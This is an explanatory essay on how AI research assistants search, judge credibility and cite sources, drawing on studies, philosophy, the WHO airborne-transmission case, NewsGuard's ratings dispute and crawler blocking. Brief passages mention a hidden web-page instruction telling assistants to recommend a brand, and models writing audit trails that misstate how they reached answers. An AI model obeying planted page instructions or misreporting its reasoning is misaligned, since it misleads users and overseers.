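# How AI research assistants should decide which sources to trust, discount or exclude

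## How a research assistant finds, judges and uses sources

An AI research assistant is a system, built on a large language model, that searches the web or a document collection, reads some of what it finds and writes an answer with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way when they search. With an ordinary search engine, people look through a list of links, open a few and decide what to believe. A research assistant does most of that work before the user sees an answer. Its source judgements are its choices about what to look for, open, rely on and cite.

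Users see little of this. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent back during about 4,200 runs. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, the average run returned about 23 pages and cited six or seven. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which searches for longer, was tested on a smaller set of questions and returned about 74 pages, of which it cited about eight. The candidate pool is all the pages a search returns, whether or not the assistant opens or cites them.

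### An invented example

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal extract lowers blood pressure, and a search returns ten pages. This example and its figures are invented.

| Page | What it is | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator's notice | A warning that no seller has approval to market the extract as a treatment for high blood pressure |
| 2 | Journal trial | A small fall in blood pressure compared with placebo, in 90 patients over twelve weeks |
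| 3 | News report of the trial on page 2 | The same result under a more confident headline |
| 4–7 | Two shop pages and two blogs | One manufacturer's press release, lightly reworded, promising a large fall |
| 8 | Forum thread | People who take the extract describing dizziness and, in two cases, fainting |
| 9 | Retracted trial | A large fall, in a paper that the journal has since withdrawn |
| 10 | AI-written page | A fluent overview that calls the extract effective and gives no references |

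Eight of the ten pages favour the extract. Of those eight, only page 2 holds original evidence that still stands.

### From the question to the cited answer

The assistant can use these pages only if it decides to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. An assistant that doesn't search because it treats the extract's effect as settled knowledge will miss a regulator's notice from last month and everything else in the table.

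If the assistant does search, it first rewrites the question. In the 171,264 donated conversations that Amani and colleagues also studied, nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Jiang and colleagues never saw GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.5 Instant search for a question exactly as the user had typed it. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English. If the best trial of the extract appeared in a Chinese journal, those runs would probably miss it, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that it was missing.

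The wording of a query also affects which sources come up. A query about the extract's "benefits" will tend to bring up shops, and one about "side effects" the forum thread. In longer runs, early results shape later queries because the assistant picks up terms from what it has just read. Later queries also get narrower, and when the assistant restricts a search to one website, it has judged its sources before seeing a page. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of queries restricted to a named website rose from 25% in the first round of searching to 55% afterwards.

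*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic process. A search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list with only a title, an address and a snippet (a few lines of text) for each entry. A fetch tool takes an address and returns the full page. The assistant alternates between the two tools until it stops and writes its answer.

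The search engine behind the tool differs by company. Amani and colleagues counted an average of 43 results per prompt on ChatGPT, 17 on Claude and 14 on DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok and were absent from Claude's, so whether the forum thread on page 8 turns up could depend on which product the user has. It could also depend on chance, because when Jiang and colleagues put each of 80 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant 20 times, 44.5% of the pages in the pool for a typical question appeared in only one run.

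OpenAI's *Web search* guide describes how developers can narrow the pool further by listing up to 100 websites to allow or block. Its sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed (an index of medical papers), a register of clinical trials and three health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Applied to the herbal extract, that list would remove the shops, the blogs and the AI-written page. It would also remove the forum thread, the only page that mentions side effects, and would keep the retracted trial if PubMed indexes it. With Anthropic's filter, Claude writes and runs code that removes irrelevant material before the results reach the model. Code that kept only passages about blood pressure would remove the report of dizziness.

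Next the assistant opens some pages and skips others. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify failures at this stage from complete records of runs. Some assistants relied on snippets without opening the page, and some stopped too early. On one benchmark, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks, and the open model MiroThinker-30B did so in one. MiroThinker kept going but more often overlooked evidence it had already retrieved. On another benchmark, websites that block automated readers spoiled 392 of MiroThinker's 4,666 steps. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that when its tool has no stored copy of a page, the model may tell the user or may simply answer from what it has. If it simply answers, the user cannot tell that a page was missing.

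One remedy appears in the sample instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, which tell the assistant to visit only addresses that an earlier search returned and to cite only pages that it opened successfully. This stops it from citing a paper after reading only a snippet. But if the journal trial on page 2 is behind a paywall, the assistant can't cite it and cites the news report on page 3 instead.

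The order of search results can also affect an assistant's answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which they knew the right answer to every question. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only whether the supporting document appeared above or below the misleading one. Putting the misleading document on top raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of ten models, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. Missing responses left the result for the tenth unclear. When they instead pasted the full text of all the evidence into the prompt, they could detect an order effect in only one model.

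Their records also distinguish pages that an assistant never opened from pages that it opened and disregarded. With the misleading document on top, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the trials where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Telling Opus 5 to read more might help, but MiniMax's problem arises after reading. The documents were only about 17 words long and the assistants had three tool calls each, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the real web.

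The assistant then weighs what it has read, and the material it retrieved strongly influences its judgment. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on contested public issues and found that giving a model arguments from authoritative sources could easily sway its stance. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts with different source labels. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Four copies of one press release in the pool could therefore get more weight than they deserve.

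Finally, the assistant writes the answer and cites its sources. Amani and colleagues found that Grok cited 1.8% of the pages its searches returned, and DeepSeek cited 34.1%. They also broke the answers into single claims and checked each claim against the pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page the search returned but the answer never cited. The list of citations is therefore a poor guide to what shaped an answer. OpenAI gives developers a list of every URL the model consulted, but users see it only if the developer chooses to show it.

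Most of these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages will have changed. The steps are the same in the companies' current documentation.

### What credibility is, and what it is not

Communication researchers have studied source credibility since at least 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss compared how people received the same message from different sources. Following that work, Schuster and colleagues define it as an attitude towards the entity that a message comes from. That definition suits a study of what models prefer, but it suits a standard less well because an attitude can be mistaken. Here source credibility means how far the origin of a claim, apart from its content, is a reason to believe it. The origin covers who made the claim, how they could know, what they could gain from it and whether they still stand by it. The manufacturer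 behind pages 4 to 7 profits if readers believe the press release, and the journal behind page 9 no longer stands by the trial.

Relevance is a different property, namely how closely a page bears on the question. The shop pages are highly relevant but deserve little belief, while a regulator's notice about some other supplement would be credible but useless. Search runs largely on relevance. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed about 158,000 answers to commercial questions over 90 days and found that the engines rank pages by how well they match the rewritten queries in meaning, and cite mostly from the top of that ranking. A shop page titled "Does this extract lower blood pressure?" is close to a perfect match. Health questions may work somewhat differently, but it would be unwise to treat a high rank or a citation as a sign of quality. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) similarly concludes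 from earlier audits that a citation reflects an engine's own search and attribution choices and does not directly measure the page's quality.

The assistant also can't tell whether a claim is true from the source's credibility alone. A careful trial can reach a wrong result by chance, and the people on the forum may be the first to notice a real side effect. The assistant can start with where a claim comes from, but it still has to examine the claim itself and any other relevant evidence.

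The assistant also has to check whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a link can be present and still fail to back the statement beside it. If the assistant wrote that the extract is safe for long-term use and cited page 2, the citation would fail even though the source is respectable, because the trial lasted only twelve weeks. An answer that quoted the press release accurately and linked to page 4 would pass any check of its citations but still mislead the user. Evaluators have begun to score the quality of a report separately from the accuracy of its citations, as in a benchmark described in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), but catching a bad source that is cited accurately requires a further test.

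### Discounting, excluding and two kinds of error

An assistant that doubts a source can discount it, giving it less weight in the conclusion, or exclude it, giving it no influence on the answer. The forum thread is a good candidate for discounting because it can't establish that the extract causes fainting, but it is a reason to mention the possibility. The retracted trial is a candidate for exclusion as evidence that the extract works. Leaving a page out of the citations doesn't exclude it, because many claims rest on uncited pages.

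False trust means relying on an unsound source, as when the assistant repeats the large fall from the press release. Wrongful exclusion means dropping a sound and relevant source, as when a filter against small studies removes page 2. Users have a better chance of catching false trust, because they may be able to click on the bad source. They can't click on a source that was wrongly excluded, or on one that a poor query never found, although nobody judged the latter.

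Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its figure with a description of its method and some statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models were asked to review that claim on its own, they caught the narrow margin almost every time. But when they were asked to combine the four sources, the impossible statistics increased the dissenting source's influence by about 74% as much as valid statistics did.

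The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting the dissenting source's figure). Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance on the source with impossible statistics fell from 0.64 to 0.19, but its reliance on the source with valid statistics also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42. No model in the study became more sceptical of the bad statistics without also becoming more sceptical of the good ones. If the researchers had measured only reliance on the bad statistics, the checklist would have looked like a success for Sonnet 4.5.

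### What it means to align these judgements

Pradhan and Goley use the term "epistemic alignment" for trust that depends on the quality of evidence rather than on how a source is presented. The assistant's confidence should drop if page 9 loses credibility, but it should not change if someone merely rewrites page 10 in the style of a journal article.

An assistant's judgements about sources should serve the user as well as track the truth, because an assistant could report only true things and still pick them to suit somebody else. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's published rules for its models, includes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI also has a principle against steering users with an agenda. An assistant that sent readers to page 4 because the shop had paid for it would break both, even if every sentence were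 accurate. The assistant should also consider why someone is asking, since the forum thread is more useful to a person who already takes blood pressure medicine than to someone settling a bet.

The last requirement is a standard that people can state and check. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to use good judgement about search results and to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". It also asks Claude to treat instructions inside a search result as information, not commands, so a hidden line on page 10 telling assistants to recommend a brand should count only as a fact about page 10. The rule on instructions is fairly easy to test, but the one on low-quality websites is harder because two careful people could read it and disagree about the forum thread. People also disagree about what the right standard is. One rule that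 is precise enough to check today is that a retracted paper should carry no weight as evidence for its own finding. A tester can run the question with page 9 in the pool and again without it, enough times to allow for ordinary variation between runs, and see whether including the page makes the assistant more confident that the extract works.

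## Choosing the standard for a trustworthy source

A retracted paper is an easy case because the journal has already withdrawn it, but most pages have had no such ruling, so the assistant needs a general standard for deciding what to trust. It could rank institutions above individuals, use published ratings, go by each source's track record, follow the user's own choices, or judge each claim regardless of who made it. In the invented example of the herbal extract, an assistant that ranks institutions first will put the forum thread about fainting near the bottom, whereas one that ignores who made a claim will take the thread more seriously, and perhaps the manufacturer's press release too.

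### What a non-expert can go on

Philosophers have already worked on this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice doesn't know enough to settle the question directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

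Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding whom to trust, because the novice can't check most of the premises. The novice can still see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other has no reply. Goldman accepts this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth delivery is a poor sign because coached witnesses have it too. Smooth writing is an even weaker sign on today's web, because a language model can produce it in defence of any position.

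Counting the experts on each side is also risky. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose X believes a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement is extra evidence for the claim only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false).

If source Y would agree with source X with a probability of 0.8 whether X was right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. Y doesn't have to be a separate witness to add evidence, though. Someone who listens to X's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none can also add some, because that person might have caught a mistake. Credentials have a related weakness, since they mostly show that established members of a field accept someone's methods and basic beliefs.

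A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. A novice can use them even without being able to judge an expert's answers when they are given, because some answers become checkable with time. For example, few people can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to see.

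An assistant can catch statistical errors that many readers would miss, as Pradhan and Goley found when models reviewed a claim on its own. But it can't rerun a clinical trial or visit the site of an outbreak, so for much of what it reads it is in the position of Goldman's novice.

### Ranking institutions above individuals

The case for putting institutions first is that they have staff who check things, procedures for correcting mistakes and a reputation to lose. The rule is also easy to apply, and it is fairly hard to cheat because few people can publish on a health ministry's site. Schuster and colleagues found that models already tend to favor institutions.

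The early debate about how COVID-19 spreads is a hard test of this standard. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground. Evidence against this was already building. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, had met to rehearse. One had symptoms, and 52 of the others fell ill. In April the aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao published a paper arguing that the world should face the reality of airborne transmission. In July Morawska and Donald Milton made the case again with the support of 239 scientists. The WHO then conceded that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but its public guidance didn't describe such spread plainly until 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's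 chief scientist at the time, later expressed regret that this hadn't happened much earlier.

An assistant that ranked institutions first would have repeated the WHO's statement in April 2020. Checking whether other health agencies agreed would have helped little if they all relied on the same textbook account of droplets. YouTube adopted a similar institution-first standard for its videos. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that month that anything going against WHO recommendations would violate the site's policy.

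Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne". Many infection-control specialists reserved it for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, so the WHO's experts probably meant something narrower by it than the public did. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but people who heard that the virus wasn't airborne still had less reason to open a window.

The standard failed because it did not let relevant expertise and direct evidence override official rank. Morawska and Milton were university scientists who had spent years studying how particles move through air. With a better standard, the assistant could have reported the WHO's position in April and added that aerosol scientists disputed it, with their reasons. This does not mean the assistant should have preferred outsiders in general. In the same months other outsiders were blaming 5G phone masts and promoting useless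 cures, and an assistant that believed whoever contradicted the WHO would have done far worse than one that believed the WHO throughout.

Ranking sources by institution can also be unfair to people who don't have one. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about who they are. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. The jury wrongs Robinson and also gets the facts wrong. Fricker doesn't count honest mistakes that involve no prejudice as testimonial injustice.

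By that definition, an assistant commits no injustice when it gives a forum thread little weight on whether an extract causes fainting, because the people posting can't establish the cause. But an institutional ranking can carry over older prejudices about whom journals publish and whom doctors believe. In spring 2020, people with lasting COVID-19 symptoms found each other on social media and named the condition Long Covid before most health agencies had recognized it. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice their prejudice and raise the speaker's credibility to compensate. If an assistant did that for a whole forum, it would also raise the credibility of sellers posing as patients. A better correction is to consider what each person is in a position to know. Patients know their own symptoms better than any agency does, even when they are wrong about the cause.

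### Using published ratings

An assistant could instead leave the ranking to people who have examined the sources closely. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources records its volunteer editors' conclusions about outlets they have repeatedly debated. The main grades are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. Editors should normally avoid citing deprecated sources, and Wikipedia's software blocks links to a further group of blacklisted sites. Each entry links to the discussions behind the grade, and editors can grade an outlet's political coverage separately from the rest. An outlet may be missing only because editors haven't debated it enough.

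NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, sells website ratings made by its own journalists. Under its published method, they score each site out of 100 on nine pass-or-fail criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
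| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Gives names and details of content creators | 5 |

A site could fail NewsGuard's criterion on repeated false content, pass all the others and still score 78, which NewsGuard labels generally credible. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too. Still, an assistant that read only the total wouldn't know which criteria the site had failed, and for a factual question that matters more than the total.

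There is good evidence that ratings of news sites reflect more than the raters' personal opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in 2023 and found that they agreed closely, although raters with similar training could share blind spots. Raters can also agree closely across thousands of sites and still disagree about the most contested ones. For example, by 2023 Wikipedia's editors had rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics and MSNBC generally reliable. NewsGuard scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, as it pointed out in a petition to an American regulator (NewsGuard, 2026).

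Both systems also grade whole outlets rather than individual claims. They would help in assessing the news report on the herbal extract, but not much in assessing the trial it describes or the forum thread.

### The legal dispute over ratings

The most common objection to ratings is that the raters are politically biased, and in the United States this has become a legal fight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the conservative Media Research Center has published studies claiming that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard responds that its criteria are apolitical and cites its scores for Fox News and MSNBC.

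Neither side's evidence settles whether the ratings are biased. A gap between the average scores of liberal and conservative outlets could come from biased raters or from real differences in how the outlets work. High scores for a few conservative outlets don't rule out bias in other ratings. A test in which raters score articles without knowing which outlet published them would be more informative.

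The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings, going back to 2018. The agency later approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG, on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its journalism. NewsGuard had already made this argument in a January petition against the demand, and the FTC rejected it in March.

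In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The settlement bars them from directing an advertiser's money according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" or views about whether news reporting is true, unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction against the agency because, according to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington questioned its lawyer about that harm on 6 October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. The FTC has also proposed a similar order for a sixth advertising group, Havas.

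The same appeals court has been more sympathetic to Media Matters, a watchdog group that the FTC also investigated. In October 2025 it voted 2–1 to leave in place an order stopping the investigation while the case continued, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

In its case against the advertising groups, the FTC alleges that companies that should have competed agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor" and used firms such as NewsGuard to apply it. The agency says this deprived advertisers of standards suited to their own needs and discriminated against ideas that fell below the floor. Its case doesn't depend on the ratings being inaccurate. The orders bind advertising groups, not AI companies, but the concern about a common floor applies to both. If several developers bought the same ratings, one rater's mistake would reach the users of all their assistants.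 A developer that uses ratings should therefore draw on more than one rater and let users see the reasons for a low grade. It should also expect political pressure on the raters, which could affect scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Going by track record

An assistant can rank sources by track record instead of status. An obscure blog that has been right about a subject for ten years would then outrank a famous newspaper that has often been wrong about it.

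But track records are hard to get. Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. New sources have no record, and many claims, such as that a policy caused a recession, never become as easy to check as a predicted eclipse. A site can also be right 98% of the time because it mostly publishes football results, which shows little about its health pages. Someone could build such a record deliberately before slipping in a false claim.

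An assistant is better placed than a juror to judge a source's track record because it can search for past claims, corrections and retractions while it works. Goldman also suggests that one person's good record can support trust in others, since people whom a proven expert has trained or vouched for probably share some of the expertise. This makes track records more widely useful, provided the assistant looks at the record on the subject in question. In April 2020 nobody had a long record on COVID-19, so an assistant would have had to decide whose work on earlier diseases was the best guide.

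### Following the user's choices

Users often have good reasons for choosing their own sources. A doctor may want only clinical trials, and a historian of propaganda may want propaganda. Users also bear the consequences of the answer, which is a reason not to let a company's preferences in newspapers determine which sources are used.

The danger is that people will choose sources that tell them what they already believe. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. An assistant that simply complied could describe the theory thoroughly but uncritically, making it look more respectable than it is. They suggest a fixed minimum standard for everyone, such as refusing to write content that incites violence. Beyond that, the assistant would add context by default and leave the user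 in control.

This works best if users control where the assistant looks but not what counts as established. If someone asks for an answer based only on the manufacturer's website, the assistant can write one, as long as it doesn't present the manufacturer's claims as established. If it knows of a regulator's warning, it should mention that too.

### Judging the claim and ignoring the source

One response to the WHO's mistake would be to have the assistant ignore names and judge each claim only by its evidence. This would protect the people Fricker describes, because prejudice about a speaker can't do harm if the speaker's identity plays no part. It would also remove the advantage a false claim gets when an official body makes it.

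*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), a reply to the debate that Goldman started, says that when experts conflict, people can either try to assess the issue for themselves or assess how reliable the experts are. It explains that Goldman and later philosophers chose to assess the experts because experts' training gives them an advantage that a novice can't make up by thinking hard about the question.

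Another difficulty is that most evidence reaches the assistant as somebody's report. The trial on page 2 supports the herbal extract only if the researchers enrolled 90 patients and recorded their blood pressure honestly. A report of a fabricated trial could have exactly the same text. Models are also easily swayed by text that looks like evidence, as they were by the impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiments.

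Defenders of this standard can reply that assistants are getting better at checking claims themselves. This reply is entirely convincing for a mathematical proof, because a computer can verify each step regardless of who wrote it. It is less convincing for a calculation from published data, since the data may be wrong, and it hardly helps with a report of what happened in a private meeting. An assistant has to rely more on the source when it can check less of the claim.

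The five standards work reasonably well together, though none is good enough alone. An assistant can start from the kind of source and its record on the subject, then lower its trust where the source stands to gain. Evidence the assistant can check should override these judgments. Ratings are most useful for outlets it knows little about. The user decides which sources the answer should cover.

### What developers tell their models

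The rules that developers have published are looser than any of these standards. They also change often, so their dates matter.

OpenAI's Model Spec is largely about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI comes first, then the developer who built the product, then the user. In a summary of an earlier update, OpenAI said that most of the document consists of guidelines that developers and users can override. A developer can therefore probably make an assistant favour one publisher's archive.

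Web pages have no authority to give instructions under this system. In an early version, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to assume that the output of tools contains "untrusted data". "Untrusted" here refers to security, so a model may still have good reason to believe the results of a peer-reviewed trial that arrives through a search tool. The guidance on credibility is more general. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models to describe significant views fairly, explain how much support each one has and give each attention in proportion to that support. A model needs some further standard to decide how much support a view has.

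Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of the agents kept choosing content farms, which are sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over better sources that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. The engineers' examples of better sources were academic PDFs and personal blogs, so they weren't simply ranking institutions above individuals. They also had a language model grade the finished reports, partly on whether the reports used primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones.

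The example prompts that Anthropic published for such a system list warning signs, including marketing language, unnamed sources, cherry-picked data and news aggregators used in place of the original report. An agent that finds such signs should flag them to the agent in charge and not pass everything on as fact. Most of these signs are features of the text, so an agent can easily check an unknown website for them, but a careful liar could also avoid them fairly easily.

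xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. A version from that month told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July a prompt for Grok 4 told the model to look for sources representing all sides on current events and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It added that there was no need to repeat this to the user. These rules were milder than an instruction from earlier in 2025 to ignore certain sources, but they still marked down a whole class of publishers before Grok had read a word. Refusing to defer blindly would have been good advice about the WHO in April 2020. The same advice is dangerous if the model then fails to be equally sceptical about the people who contradict the authorities. It would also be fairer to tell users about the assumption of media bias, since some of them would disagree with it.

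### Making the assistant show its standard

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, focus more on what an assistant should have to demonstrate before people rely on its judgement than on which sources are good. They want it to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists. It should also recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a fringe disputes it loudly. In the airborne case, a useful assistant would have reported that specialists disagreed about how to interpret the outbreaks.

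They also want an assistant to produce an audit trail on request. The trail would list the criteria it used to vet sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the herbal extract, it might show that the small trial counted for most and the press release for almost nothing, and that a larger trial showing no effect would reverse the answer. A user who disagreed with the standard could then see exactly which part they disagreed with.

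Some of their other proposals concern the information that assistants draw on. Cryptographically signed records could show who created a piece of content and with what technology, although Marchal and colleagues warn that such records could also be used for surveillance. Signatures would help against impostors, but they would not have revealed the error in the WHO's statement of March 2020, which really did come from the WHO. Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted knowledge that libraries, universities and similar bodies would maintain as a reference. A sanctuary compiled in early 2020 might well have included the textbook view of droplets, so its keepers would need a quick way to correct it. The choice of keepers would be contentious. Marchal and colleagues accept that standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures, and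 they want experts, educators and community representatives to help set the rules.

The audit trail may be inaccurate, because a model can reach its answer in one way and then write a plausible account of another. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that research on the internal workings of models will eventually let auditors see how a model weighed its evidence. Until then, a tester can remove the source listed as most important and see whether the answer changes.

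## What has been filtered before the assistant judges a page

Even an accurate audit trail covers only the pages that reached the assistant. By then, the wording of the query, the search engine, the websites' own rules, publishers' contracts and the operator's settings have each removed some pages. An assistant can correctly judge every page it receives and still give a poor answer because the best evidence never reached it. This is one reason a better search tool can improve answers more than better reasoning does.

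### The query, the index and the operator's settings

A search engine searches an index rather than the live web. The index is a stored collection of pages that the engine's crawler (a program that visits websites automatically) has already fetched. No query can find a page that isn't in the index, and an assistant will rarely open a result that ranks fortieth.

The wording of the query can favour one answer. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that a query built around a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it. "Does the extract lower blood pressure?" matches "the extract lowered blood pressure" more closely than "we observed no difference between groups". Authors are also less likely to mention negative findings in the title, abstract or keywords, the parts that literature databases usually search. Language has a similar effect, since an English query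 brings up mostly English pages.

An operator's list of allowed websites can shrink the pool of sources more than the operator intended. If the operator allows five newspapers and three of them block the search tool's crawler, the assistant can search only two. Sometimes the assistant can't open a page and sees only a snippet. Search engines tend to choose snippets that match the query, so a snippet about blood pressure will probably leave out what the page says about dizziness.

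### Which sites turn AI crawlers away

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Site owners can set different rules for different bots by name. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, OAI-SearchBot supports ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to a user's question. A site that blocks only GPTBot is still open to ChatGPT's search, so figures on how many sites block training bots can overstate how much a research assistant is unable to reach.

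*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for accuracy and political bias. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) did a similar check on 3,668 outlets. It used the same organisation's ratings, so any mistakes in them would affect both studies.

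| Measure | Reputable or high accuracy | Misinformation or low accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt shuts out at least one AI crawler, September 2023 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 23% | 4.6% |
| The same, May 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in the file | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Server refuses a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Robots.txt shuts out GPTBot, 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 55.4% | 3.7% |

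The gap also exists for bots that fetch pages for users. In May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites blocked any one AI bot. If a search would otherwise return 80 pages from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites, removing 45% of the first group and 5% of the second would leave 44 and 19. The share from misinformation sites would rise from 20% to about 30%, even if the model misjudged none of the pages. The real effect could be smaller, because a search engine may replace the missing pages with others from reputable sites.

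Popularity explains only part of the difference. The two groups behaved much alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but diverged further down the ranking. Money probably explains another part, because a newspaper that sells its reporting loses readers when a chatbot summarises it, while a site that wants to spread a message gains from being copied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that only 4.0% of shopping sites among the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot, compared with more than 14% of news and politics sites. For a question about the herbal extract, blocking would therefore remove a larger share of newspapers than of shops.

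Robots.txt is only a request, but a server can also refuse to send the page. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited homepages under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of reputable sites refused, as did about a quarter of misinformation sites. If refusals were the only filter, the mix of sites ClaudeBot could read would stay about the same. Under a second name, Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names, only one also disallowed both in its robots.txt file. Some of the others may have been using a hosting company's default settings.

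Crawlers don't always obey robots.txt either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies which found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected it, but *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) reports that AI bots ignored the instructions of a local newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area. Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* reports that the consultancy Five Blocks studied 44 news sites on eight AI engines and found that blocking doesn't always have the result publishers expect.

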